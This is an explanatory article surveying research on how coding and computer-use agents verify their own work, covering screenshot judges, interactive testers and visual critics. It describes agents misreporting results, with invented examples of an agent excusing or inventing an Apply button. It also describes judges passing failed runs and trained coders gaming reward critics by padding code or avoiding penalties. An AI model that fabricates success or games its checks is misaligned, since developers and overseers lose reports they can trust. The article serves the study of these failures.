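A proper test would show a model the same screenshot of the checkout page several times, changing only what the model is told beforehand. It could be told that the page has an Apply button, that the button may be missing, or nothing. If the model noticed that the button was missing less often after being told that the page had one, expectation would be the likely cause. A coding agent that has just written the button is in a similar position, and it may also be biased towards approving its own work.

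## Experiments on agents that check their own work

A coding agent can misreport its own screenshot by missing a fault, seeing it but not treating it as a fault, or describing the image inaccurately. A developer who reads only the report may not be able to tell that it is wrong.

### Three ways a screenshot report can be wrong

Suppose the agent types SAVE10 into the checkout page on a phone, scrolls to the end and takes a screenshot. The picture shows the discount field, a total of 50.00 and the payment bar, but no Apply button. Here are three invented reports that all get the page wrong:

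- **The agent doesn't see the fault.** "The phone layout looks right. The discount field is legible and the payment bar stays at the bottom."
- **The agent sees the fault and excuses it.** "The Apply button isn't visible here, probably because the test window is shorter than a real phone. The feature is complete."
- **The agent reports something the picture doesn't show.** "The Apply button appears under the discount field, and the total has dropped to 45.00."

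If an agent mentions the missing button but excuses it, an attentive developer can catch the problem without opening the screenshot. The problem is harder to catch if the agent reports seeing a button that isn't there, because the report then contains the evidence the developer hoped for.

A larger or tighter crop might help an agent that overlooked the gap, but not one that noticed it and explained it away. Planted-fault tests such as *ScreenProof* mostly measure whether a model sees a fault, while other experiments examine how models use the evidence they have.

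### Passing work that failed

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested how well models that can read images judge the work of other agents. They collected about 1,300 recorded runs from VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, and OSWorld, which has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The agents had completed 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks.

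Each judge received the task and the whole sequence of screenshots and actions, then labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure, and only "success" counted as a pass. The researchers took the correct answers from scripts that could inspect the state of the site or computer. They first repaired the web benchmark's scripts, which then agreed with human labels on 98% of a separate set of runs.

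The table shows how five of the judges did with an ordinary one-step judgement and with the researchers' two-step remedy:

| Judge | Failed runs passed, one step | Failed runs passed, two steps | Successful runs rejected, one step | Successful runs rejected, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 49% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
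| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

Andrade and colleagues found that all 14 judge set-ups they tested approved failed runs more often than they rejected successful ones, a tendency they call agreement bias. GPT-5 had the lowest false-pass rate, but it is now an old model, so current ones may do better.

Much of the bias seems to come from the judge making excuses for failed runs. One task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge passed the run and wrote a justification for it. In another case, the judge accepted an answer that nothing in the run supported.

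Several common remedies did little to stop the model from passing failed runs. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 56% of the failed runs when it answered directly, 53% when it reasoned step by step, and 52% when its verdict was the most frequent of eight answers. Voting helps only if most of the answers are right, and the model gave the right verdict on failed web runs 48% of the time. Access to web search didn't help either.

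Using a judge from a different family of models did not remove the bias either. A weaker judge made the bias worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 72% of the failed runs by an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash successful.

### Stating what success looks like first

The two-step remedy first gives the model only the task and the opening screenshot, and asks it to describe how people usually do such a task. In a second call, the model receives that description and the full run, then gives its verdict. For the cheapest-product task, the description would mention comparing or sorting prices, which would help the model notice that the agent did neither.

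On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer false passes when it wrote the description and the verdict in separate calls. Asking for both in one call lowered its false-pass rate only from 53% to 51%. Splitting the same instructions into two calls lowered it to 33%, and using a prompt written specifically for the description lowered it to 29%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that can already see the run tends to write a description that fits it. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written without sight of the faulty code had a similar advantage.

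An agent could do the same for the checkout page. Before opening the screenshot, it would list what a shopper on a phone should find, such as a code field, an Apply button they can tap, and a total that drops when they tap it and stays lower after a reload. If the screenshot shows no button, the page fails an item on the list, and the agent can't just decide that it looks fine.

The remedy also makes judges reject more good work (last two columns of the table). Some of those rejections are debatable, because the benchmark's scripts accept an agent that buys the first result without checking prices if that product happens to be the cheapest.

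Andrade and colleagues tested whether stricter judging was useful by sending the judge's objections back to the web agent. The agent completed 45% of the tasks alone, 46% with a one-step judge and 54% with a two-step judge. The two-step judge wrongly rejected finished work on 7.4% of tasks. The agent still ended with a correct result on most of these, and it turned a success into a failure on only 0.8% of tasks.

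The errors that remained were often visual. A description of success can tell a model what to look for, but the model can still misread the picture. In one task, the agent and the judge both miscounted the objects in a picture. In another, the judge noticed that the agent had stopped too early but missed that it had also miscounted some red keys and put a comment in the wrong place. To catch the misplaced comment, the judge would have needed to identify which small button the agent clicked.

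### Whether models favour their own visual errors

A coding agent that inspects its own page uses the same model to write the code and to check the result, so it may repeat its mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with six open-weight models and questions about medical images, such as what a scan shows or which side of the body a finding is on. Each model answered the questions, then judged wrong answers from all six models in a new conversation that didn't identify which model had written them.

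Some models accept nearly everything, and some wrong answers look right to every judge, so the researchers adjusted for both. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90% of its own.

The judges didn't know who had written the answers, so this result probably isn't due to a bias toward their own answers. A model that misreads an image once may simply misread it again. When the researchers hid the known wrong answers and asked the models to solve the problems from scratch, the models gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

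This seems to conflict with the success of Andrade and colleagues' remedy, which also has the model think before it sees the work. But their first step draws on what the model knows about web tasks, while answering a medical question again requires looking at the same picture again. I expect a list of requirements to help an agent that excuses a missing button more than one that mistakes part of the payment bar for the button.

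Narrower questions helped somewhat. Jin and colleagues had each model identify a visual detail that would show whether the answer it had accepted or a rival answer was right. In a fresh conversation, the model then described that part of the image without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the description into a verdict. This caught 24% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the correct ones. For the checkout page, a neutral question such as "What is directly below the discount field?" might work better than "Is the Apply button there?"

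An agent that judges its own wrong answer to be correct may never fix it. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback for five rounds, they corrected only 1.5 to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

The medical setting and the size of the models limit how far these numbers apply. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average, but most were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. Models could well favor their own errors on web pages too, since the explanation isn't specific to medicine, but Jin and colleagues didn't test interfaces.

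### Contradiction and fabrication

A report can also describe things that the screenshots don't show. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, divide such claims into two kinds:

- In a **contradiction**, the evidence shows one thing and the agent claims another. The total in the screenshot is 50.00, but the agent reports 45.00.
- In a **fabrication**, the agent claims something for which there is no evidence at all. It reports that the shop emailed a receipt, although no screenshot shows an email or a message about one.

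In a real example of contradiction, an agent opened a research paper's abstract, which gave an improvement of 2.8%, and reported 6.2%.

A judge can prove that an agent's claim contradicts the evidence with a single screenshot, if it finds the right one and reads it correctly. It has to search the whole run and find no support for a claim to establish that the agent fabricated it. A judge that receives only the last few screenshots may therefore label a claim as fabricated when the support for it appeared earlier.

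Rosset and colleagues count an incomplete search as a separate error, which they call omission. For example, an agent looking for the highest-ranked hockey team in a conference checked only one of the conference's two divisions. But the researchers let an agent conclude that something doesn't exist when that is a reasonable inference from not finding it, such as reporting that a business has no online booking after looking through its pages.

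The Universal Verifier is meant to catch these errors. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then selects the screenshots most relevant to each one. It scores the run first from the agent's text and actions, then again with the screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have claimed something that didn't happen. Checking a typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls, which is a lot for a small page edit.

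The researchers compared it with two older judges on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators:

| Judge and model | Failed runs passed, in-house | Failed runs passed, outside | Successful runs rejected, in-house | Successful runs rejected, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
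| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

Giving the older judges a newer model greatly reduced their false passes but made them reject more successful runs. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false passes on both sets, although it rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

The 1% figure probably makes the verifier look more accurate than it is, because the researchers refined it on the in-house runs. The annotators settled on the outside labels after reading the verifier's verdicts, which may have influenced them. Against the annotators' earlier labels, the verifier passed only 5% of the failed runs but rejected 62% of the successful ones.

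Annotators changed 34 verdicts on success, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at UPS locations because they sounded like normal UPS services, then checked again and found that no screenshot showed them. People can evidently overlook a plausible fabrication too. In some of the other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

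These rates cover whole runs, so they don't measure how often the judges miss contradictions or fabrications. The verifier counted hallucinations, which include both, on three sets of web tasks. It found 0.8 to 1.1 per run for Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, and 0.4 to 0.5 for GPT-5. Rosset and colleagues don't say how many were of each kind.

### How much of the problem is vision

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied checking without images, using ten agents that type commands and read the text output. For every run, model judges found the point when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point and ran the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was correct.

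The agents checked 99.53% of their first complete solutions. Their checks detected only 61.43% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. Out of 100 wrong solutions, an agent would detect about 61 and repair about 30 of those. It would leave about 31 detected but unfixed and miss the other 39.

Only 52% of the solutions that passed a check were correct, so a pass was weak evidence. That figure would be higher on easier tasks. The published rates imply that only about 30% of the first solutions were correct. If 80% had been correct, about 90% of the solutions that passed the same checks would have been correct.

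When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, and 90% of correct solutions passed their checks. The frontier models in *ScreenProof* raised false alarms more often. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that reading pictures adds many false alarms and that agents miss many faults with or without pictures.

Better vision alone wouldn't make agents reliable checkers. An agent can miss a fault in text because none of its tests covers it, and an agent that takes only desktop screenshots can't find a fault that appears only on phones. To separate the effect of vision from the effect of how an agent checks, researchers would have to show the same agent the same faults both as text and as pictures. Guo and colleagues came closer to this by testing models with and without screenshots.

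Luo and colleagues also found that agents can learn to check their work better. They had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model take over to check and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger model's part of the run. Across three small models, this raised the share of tasks solved by 10 to 17 percentage points. It worked better than training on the stronger model's complete runs, in which the stronger model checked only its own solutions.

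The study ran the agents in a single set-up, which may have encouraged them to check so often. Models labelled the outcome of each check, so the detection rates depend partly on those labels.

### Reviewing finished code and hearing that it failed

Some teams use a separate agent to check the work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested how well models review finished code, using tasks from 140 open-source Python projects. The projects' own tests, which the agents couldn't see, determined which solutions were correct.

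Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 solutions. Half were wrong, and each wrong solution had a correct counterpart that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Seven accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong solutions. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones.

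A fresh reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable check, even when there are no images to misread. These reviewers had less information than a person trying out the running program, so the result doesn't show that a separate agent would fail if it opened the page and used it.

Missed errors also affect later work. In the main experiment, agents handled 280 sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. On average, they finished 51% of the sequences with every hidden test passing. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. Part of that gap exists because harder requests tend to occur together, but starting the same requests from the developers' correct code still lowered the failure rate by 9 to 19 percentage points.

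The researchers then told the agent "verification failed" after each failed request, without saying why, and allowed one attempt at a repair. The average share of completed sequences rose from 51% to 59%. With the message, agents repaired 28 to 60% of newly failing tests by the next request, depending on the model, compared with 8 to 30% without it. The paper's introduction reports a lower range, a tenth to a third, for the share of failed requests repaired, so the size of the benefit depends on how one counts it. The repairs also broke some working tests, raising the share of sequences with such a break by 3 to 9 percentage points.

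More specific feedback worked faster. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. For the checkout page, "on a phone, the bar covers the Apply button" should likewise be more useful than "that's wrong".

These messages came from tests that checked against the known right answer, but a screenshot judge will sometimes reject good work. Cuadron and Gupta therefore also rejected some correct solutions at random. In about 98% of these cases, the code still passed its tests after the unnecessary repair. In *ScreenProof*, by contrast, a model acting on another model's specific findings sometimes damaged clean pages. The two studies measured harm differently, but an agent may do less damage when told only that something is wrong than when told about a specific fault that doesn't exist.

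## Code, still images and live use compared with human verdicts

Planted faults and hidden tests give researchers known answers to check a model's verdicts against. No such test can show which of two versions of an online shop serves customers better, so researchers have people use the finished pages and record their verdicts. Models then judge the same pages from source code, from screenshots or by operating them, and the researchers measure how closely the models' verdicts match the human ones.

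### What agreement with people can establish

High agreement suggests that a model judge could replace the human reviewers it was compared with, on similar pages and with similar instructions, but it doesn't show that their shared verdicts are correct. If neither the reviewers nor the model reload the checkout page, they will all miss the lost discount and approve the page, and their verdicts will count as perfect agreement.

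Studies also measure agreement in different ways. Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts that match. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that marks every page 20 points too high can still have a perfect correlation of 1. Rank correlations often compare rankings of models, based on scores averaged over hundreds of pages. An agent checking one page depends on a single verdict, so percentage agreement is the most relevant measure.

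### How people labelled the pages in WebDevJudge

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started with 10,501 requests from WebDev Arena, where users vote on web pages that two models build for the same request. They removed duplicates, pages that didn't load and requests that needed little interaction. They then sampled the rest and checked them by hand, which left 654 pairs of pages.

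Two of the researchers used both pages in each of 100 pairs and recorded a winner or a tie, instead of relying on the original votes. They agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs and with the original voter on 53%. Excluding ties, those figures rose to 91% and 77%, so the two researchers' disagreements were mostly about whether a difference mattered rather than which page was better.

They then introduced rubrics, lists of about 30 yes-or-no checks on a page's purpose, visible elements and behaviour. The guidelines also required annotators to judge from actual use, and to put working features ahead of looks unless the request was about design. With rubrics, the two people agreed on 92% of 50 pairs. Agreement was 89.7% in a later check on a sample of the final labels.

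Part of that improvement may come from more careful inspection, but both people also follow a rubric that specifies what to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the rubrics, and Li and colleagues found some of its criteria too specific or too broad. The final labels are repeatable, but other users might not agree with them.

### Code against the first screenshot

The models had to predict the final label for each pair. Always choosing the second page would match the label 42% of the time. People making the same comparisons matched the labels 84.6% of the time, and GPT-4.1, the best model judge, matched them 70.3% of the time.

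Five models that can read images judged the pairs with different evidence:

| Judge | First screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

Every judge did better with the code than with the picture, and adding the picture to the code helped by at most 2.6 points. When the judges scored one page at a time instead of comparing two, adding the picture made three of the five worse. Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added screenshots to a text record of the page.

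However, the set-up favoured code. Each screenshot showed a page before anyone had clicked anything, while the requests all called for interaction and the guidelines put function first. Screenshots would probably matter more for a request to restyle a page. The models are also old, and newer ones may read images better.

About half of GPT-4.1's errors were on ties. Going by its published scores, it named the right winner in 83% of the pairs that had one, but recognised only 5 of the 109 ties. An agent that asks a model whether an edit improved a page will therefore usually be told that one version is better, even if a person would see no real difference. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict on 15 to 17% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the pages.

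### Why operating the page didn't simply win

Li and colleagues also built an interactive judge. It turned each rubric into tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model designed to operate screens, carried them out on the live page. The page that passed the larger share of checks won. This judge matched the labels on 60.6% of the pairs, ten points below GPT-4.1 with code and screenshots.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring method. The interactive judge rated each page separately, while GPT-4.1 saw both at once. Seeing both pages improved the models' agreement with the labels by about eight points on average. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 applied the interactive judge's rubrics to one page at a time without operating it, they agreed with the labels on 65.0% and 66.3% of the pairs, respectively. This fairer comparison leaves a gap of four to six points, some of which may reflect the choice of model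 more than the form of evidence.

A second test shows more clearly what each form of evidence is good for. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 502 tasks, each asking whether one feature of a page worked, and the researchers labelled each task by using the live page. They found that 279 of the features worked and 223 didn't. The published results imply these error rates:

| Judge and evidence | Broken features passed | Working features rejected | "Works" verdicts that were right | "Doesn't work" verdicts that were right |
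|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, live page | 19% | 30% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1, code | 43% | 10% | 72% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3, code | 51% | 6% | 70% | 86% |

UI-TARS, which used the interface live, and GPT-4.1, which read the code, were both right 75% of the time, but they made opposite mistakes. UI-TARS tended to fail features that worked, and GPT-4.1 tended to pass features that were broken. A model reading code can find the lines meant to handle a button and assume that they work, but in 36% of the broken cases the element was there and did nothing. So live use is better evidence that a feature works, and reading the code is better evidence that it is broken.

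### How a tester's mistake becomes a page's defect

One task involved a "regenerate" button that was on the page. UI-TARS didn't find the button in the screenshot and gave the verdict that the task was impossible, which blamed the page for the agent's own failure.

In the full comparison, overlooking one button would also lower a page's score by about 3% of the maximum, because a typical rubric has about 11 checks on behaviour that together make up a third of the score. That could change which page wins a close comparison, and someone reading only the result couldn't tell that the button was there. Running out of steps can have the same effect, because the tester had only 5 for a simple interaction and 15 for a complex one.

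As a remedy, the researchers counted a behaviour as working if either UI-TARS or a model reading the code marked it as working. This raised agreement from 65.0% to 66.2% using GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% using DeepSeek-V3. The rule can pass working features whose buttons UI-TARS overlooks, but it also passes any broken feature that the code-reading model wrongly marks as working. An agent could instead report "I couldn't find the button" separately from "the button doesn't work", so a developer knows which claim to check.

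Operating the page doesn't help when a judge misunderstands the requirement. One rubric required a row of stars to rate "Demonstration", and the page had such a row for "Presentation". The instructions allowed different wording, and people accepted the page. The interactive judge and a model that judged without using the page both rejected it.

### A more accurate interactive tester

*You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from live testing. Its benchmark has 194 tasks in which a model builds software from scratch, such as a game or a data tool. Each task has a short description and a list of features, and some include images, audio or data for the software to use.

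Their tester, AppEvalPilot, works in three steps:

1. It writes about 15 to 20 test cases from the requirements.
2. It carries them out with the mouse and keyboard, using both screenshots and the accessibility tree, and changes its plan when something unexpected happens.
3. It marks each case as a pass, a fail or uncertain.

The researchers validated AppEvalPilot on 49 projects built with Lovable, a commercial app generator. Three quality-assurance specialists ran AppEvalPilot's test cases by hand and separately scored every feature on each project's list. AppEvalPilot's verdicts on the test cases were 92% accurate, compared with 60 to 76% for five other interactive testers. Its feature scores correlated with the specialists' scores at 0.85. The paper's conclusion gives an accuracy of "up to 87%" and doesn't explain the difference.

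The 92% measures how accurately AppEvalPilot judged its own test cases, so it doesn't account for cases that AppEvalPilot should have written but didn't. The feature scores are a better check for such omissions because the list of features came from the task. The scoring also treats "uncertain" as a fail, so a page can again lose marks because the tester had difficulty.

AppEvalPilot still seems to pass too many test cases. On average it passed 74%, while the specialists passed 65%. If those averages cover the same cases, nearly all of its mistakes were false passes, like those of the judges in Andrade and colleagues' experiments.

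### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues modelled their interactive judge on the same sequence of planning, testing and summing up, so the general method doesn't explain the difference. But AppEvalPilot had to decide whether a stated behaviour occurred, whereas the judges in *WebDevJudge* had to predict which page people preferred, or whether they called it a tie. Those preferences also reflected appearance, and the judges often had only a brief request to work from.

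The studies also used code and pictures differently. Bian and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each project's code quality and rate its screenshots for looks. On average, the code scores were 2.8 times as far from the specialists' scores as AppEvalPilot's were, and the screenshot scores were 3.3 times as far. But the specialists scored the share of features that worked, and a page can look good without working. In *WebDevJudge*, the models reading code had the user's request and judged the page against it.

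The results are close on the narrower question of whether a feature works. Bian and colleagues also tested a version of UI-TARS, which was 75% accurate, the same as UI-TARS-1.5 on the 502 single-feature tasks. AppEvalPilot's advantage therefore seems to come from how it tests. Its test cases probably help, since the other testers' results improved by 0.17 on average when they used them. The accessibility tree may also help, because it would list a "regenerate" button that a model misses in a picture.

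### From screenshots plus code to recorded interaction

The Qwen Team needed an automatic judge for training models to build web pages. The judge's score is the reward, so a model learns to produce whatever scores well, including pages that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

The team's first judge, described in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), read the source code and a few screenshots, then scored each page against a checklist of about 26 items. The researchers tested it on 671 tasks, using pages from eight models. The rank correlation between the judge's ranking of the models and people's ranking was 0.81 or 0.91, depending on which Qwen model acted as judge. But the judge agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of comparisons between two pages. Random guessing would agree 33% of the time if each comparison could end in a win, a loss or a tie.

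A judge that is unreliable on single pages can still rank models well, because its errors partly cancel out over many pages. Suppose one model's page is better on all 671 tasks, and a judge picks the better page just 55% of the time. If its errors are independent, it still has a better than 99% chance of favouring the right model overall. A coding agent that asks about one page doesn't benefit from this averaging. The version of the judge with the higher rank correlation was worse on individual contests.

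The team also notes that the screenshots can miss some behaviour, such as menus that open on a click and errors that appear when someone submits a form, so the judge has to infer it from the code. During training, models learned to write longer and longer stylesheets and scripts because this raised their scores.

The team then moved to an interactive judge:

1. A model reads the page's accessibility tree and other browser information, then writes the whole list of actions in advance.
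2. Playwright carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen, changes to the DOM and console messages.
3. A second model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

Planning every action at once costs less than letting an agent choose each one after seeing the result of the last, and the team wanted to avoid errors that build up from step to step. But the plan can't adapt if, say, an unexpected pop-up covers the next button.

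With this judge, the trained models scored higher on test tasks and their code stopped growing. In a separate experiment, the team had a model write four answers to each request, used the interactive judge to select among them, and trained the model on the selected answers. The model's score in human evaluations rose from 78 to 84. The published comparison is with the model before this training, so it doesn't show how much the score would have risen if the older judge had selected the answers.

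The model's rating on an automated benchmark also rose, by 36 points. This is weaker evidence, because the benchmark appears to use the same interactive judge, and repeating parts of the process moved other models' ratings by up to 30 points. *The Verification Horizon* does not report how often the interactive judge agrees with people on individual pages, so the improvement over the first judge's 34 to 41% agreement is unknown.

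### A fixed checklist and recorded evidence

Lei, Che and colleagues (2026), in *WebCompass*, use stricter rules to stop an interactive judge from adjusting its standards to the page. For newly built websites, the judge is Claude Code, a coding agent, with control of a real browser. It works in four stages:

1. **Checklist.** A model writes 10 to 16 items from the request, each with actions to perform, an expected result and scoring rules. Nobody may add or change criteria after this.
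2. **Interaction.** The agent performs the actions and saves screenshots, records of the DOM and console messages.
3. **Test code.** The agent writes a small test for each item. If the test fails because the page names an element differently, the agent may change how the test finds the element, but not the result it expects.
4. **Scoring.** The agent gives each item a score and a reason. Any score without a screenshot, test result or console message to support it is void.

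On the checkout page, one item might be "enter SAVE10, press Apply, and the total is 45". If the test looks for a button named `#apply` but the button is named `#apply-code`, the agent is allowed to correct the name, but not to change the expected total from 45 to 50 just because the page shows 50. When a test fails, the agent also has to inspect the code and try again before giving a score, which should prevent some mistakes like the one with the "regenerate" button.

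These rules can't make up for a poor checklist. If no item mentions a reload, the lost discount won't affect the score, even if the agent notices it during testing. Evidence can also mislead, for instance if a test calls the Apply button's code directly, bypassing the payment bar.

Lei and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgements on 200 samples. For new websites, the correlation was 0.93 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and 0.76 with Claude Haiku 4.5, so agreement with humans still depends heavily on which model follows the procedure. An evaluation cost $4.66 on average with Opus and $1.02 with Haiku.

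The researchers don't report how well the human raters agreed with each other, which makes 0.93 hard to interpret. They also didn't test the procedure without its safeguards, so it's unclear how much the fixed checklist or the evidence rule contributed. They acknowledge that the agent can't keep up with fast-changing pages such as browser games.

For edits and repairs to existing pages, which are closer to a coding agent's everyday work, the judge examines the code changes, error logs and before-and-after screenshots without operating the page. With Opus, the correlations with human verdicts were 0.94 for edits and 0.96 for repairs, slightly higher than for the live tests of new websites. Small changes leave less to judge, so the higher correlations don't show that still images are better evidence. For repairs, the judge also received the correct code and a screenshot of the correctly repaired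 page, which a coding agent doesn't have when it checks its own repair.

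## Trials that give coding agents a browser while they work

The judges in the previous section assessed finished pages, but a coding agent can use the same kinds of evidence while it works. It can open the page, find a fault and edit the code before reporting that the task is done. To find out whether this improves the finished work, researchers give the same model the same tasks with and without a browser, then grade the results with a separate test.

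An agent that receives a bug report also gets another turn at the code, and it might have fixed the bug by rereading the code without opening a browser. The most informative trials therefore include an agent that keeps working but can't see the page.

### Rebuilding desktop programs

*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 984 desktop programs. Each task gave the model written instructions and screenshots of a real Linux application, and the model had to rebuild the interface in Python. A test script then started the program, found its controls through the accessibility tree, clicked and typed, and checked colours and layout. A program succeeded only if it passed every step of its test, typically about nine.

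The researchers' system, VF-Coder, uses three agents. A planner divides up the work, an operator runs the program and looks for faults by clicking through it, and a fixer edits the code. All three ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers compared them with a single attempt by the same model, with two command-line coding agents that used only text, and with versions of VF-Coder that lacked some of the feedback:

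| How Gemini 3 Flash worked | Tasks solved | Programs that didn't start | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 21.7% | 25.2% | $0.015 |
| Gemini CLI, text only | 24.8% | 7.1% | $0.131 |
| Cursor CLI, text only | 25.5% | 1.6% | $0.173 |
| VF-Coder without the operator | 24.8% | 3.3% | $0.135 |
| VF-Coder, operator's written report only | 27.6% | 5.3% | $0.196 |
| Full VF-Coder, report and screenshot | 28.3% | 4.5% | $0.206 |

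The full system solved 6.6 percentage points more tasks than a single attempt, at 14 times the cost. Nearly half of the gain (3.1 points) came from debugging with text alone. A quarter of the programs from first attempts didn't start, and an error message is often enough to repair a program that crashes. Adding the operator gained another 2.9 points. Showing the fixer a screenshot of the fault as well as the operator's description added only 0.65 points, or about six tasks.

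The operator both looks at the program and uses it, so the trial can't separate the benefits of the two. It suggests that the benefit comes mostly from finding the fault. Once the fixer has a written description, the screenshot helps mainly with appearance. On a visual similarity scale from 0 to 1, adding the screenshot raised the score from 0.54 to 0.56, compared with 0.43 for a single attempt.

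Liu and colleagues report only one run per condition, so a difference of six tasks could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash also drafted the test scripts, although a program checked them against the instructions. Using a stronger model instead gave a similar improvement, with GPT-5.2 solving 27.0% of the tasks in a single attempt at $0.175 per task.

The results on web pages were mixed. On 101 website tasks, VF-Coder repaired code from another tool, Bolt.diy, and accuracy rose from 31.8% to 41.8%. But Gemini 3 Flash both made the repairs and judged the results, and Bolt.diy was not given an extra round of text-only debugging for comparison. On 80 difficult static pages, VF-Coder's scores for page blocks, text, position and colour were all within two points of those from a single attempt.

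### Training a coder on a vision model's scores

A model can also receive visual feedback during training. In *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a small model writes a page, a browser renders it, and a larger vision model scores the result and suggests improvements. The small model can revise its page several times, and the scores serve as its reward in training. The researchers used 3,000 front-end tasks to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are now old and were never among the strongest models.

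As in *The Verification Horizon*, the coder may learn to please the critic instead of building better pages. Li and colleagues guard against this during training in several ways:

- The browser takes three screenshots, one after loading and two more at one-second intervals. If any of them is invalid, the reward is zero. The critic also reads the code, so without this rule it could reward code that looks convincing but doesn't run.
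- The reward shrinks once an answer passes 12,000 tokens and reaches zero at 14,000, which discourages padding.
- The system accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far. Otherwise the model tries again, up to ten times.

The last rule replaced a penalty for revisions that made a page worse. The model had learned to avoid that penalty by asking for feedback less often.

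Accepting only improvements prevents a good page from getting worse by the critic's measure, but it can't correct the critic's mistakes. It may even make them matter more, since keeping the best of up to ten scores favours pages that the critic happens to overrate. Final tests that don't involve the critic are therefore essential. The researchers had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the pages, and they also ran unit tests and end-to-end browser tests:

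| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Visual score out of 100 | Unit tests passed | Browser-tested tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.6 | 65.0% | 3.0% |
| Trained on the critic's scores, no revisions | 24.9 | 63.3% | 3.5% |
| ReLook, critic switched off after training | 25.4 | 67.5% | 4.2% |
| ReLook, critic still available | 27.9 | not tested | not tested |

The second row shows why separate tests are useful. The visual score rose while the share of unit tests passed fell, as one would expect if a model had learned to make pages look good without making them work. The fall was small, though, and the same training raised Llama's unit-test result from 57.5% to 61.8%. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and other inputs, warns that visual critics can overfit to static appearance and recommends reporting visual scores, task completion and code checks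 separately.

The most independent check came from five annotators, who ran pages from ReLook and from the untrained model without knowing which was which. On 100 tasks, the majority preferred ReLook's page in 50, saw no difference in 30 and preferred the untrained model's in 20. So the training improved the pages in people's judgment, not just the critic's scores. But the annotators didn't compare ReLook with the version trained without revisions, so their votes don't show which part of the method helped.

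Training used 64 graphics processors for 80 minutes per step. At the maximum of 40 steps, that comes to about 3,400 processor-hours.

*WebWorld* (2026) relies less on the vision model, using it only to suggest what is wrong with a page. A repair counts only if rerunning the page in a browser shows that it made progress and preserved what already worked.

### Runtime facts instead of opinions

A developer whose test fails might open the page and look up the exact style of an element. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) automates this step for coding agents. It uses Web-Bench, a set of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. Every task builds on the previous task's code and must pass Playwright tests. If the agent fails a task twice, it forfeits the rest of the project.

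WatchPoint comes in after a failed first attempt:

1. A diagnostic model reads the task, the failed assertions and some of the source code. It writes a Playwright script that opens the page, uses it if necessary and measures whatever might explain the failure.
2. The same model writes a second script for the terminal, which can inspect files, query the server or check for type errors.
3. Both scripts run once and print names and values, such as `flex_wrap: wrap`.
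4. The coding agent receives these values with the test errors and makes its second attempt.

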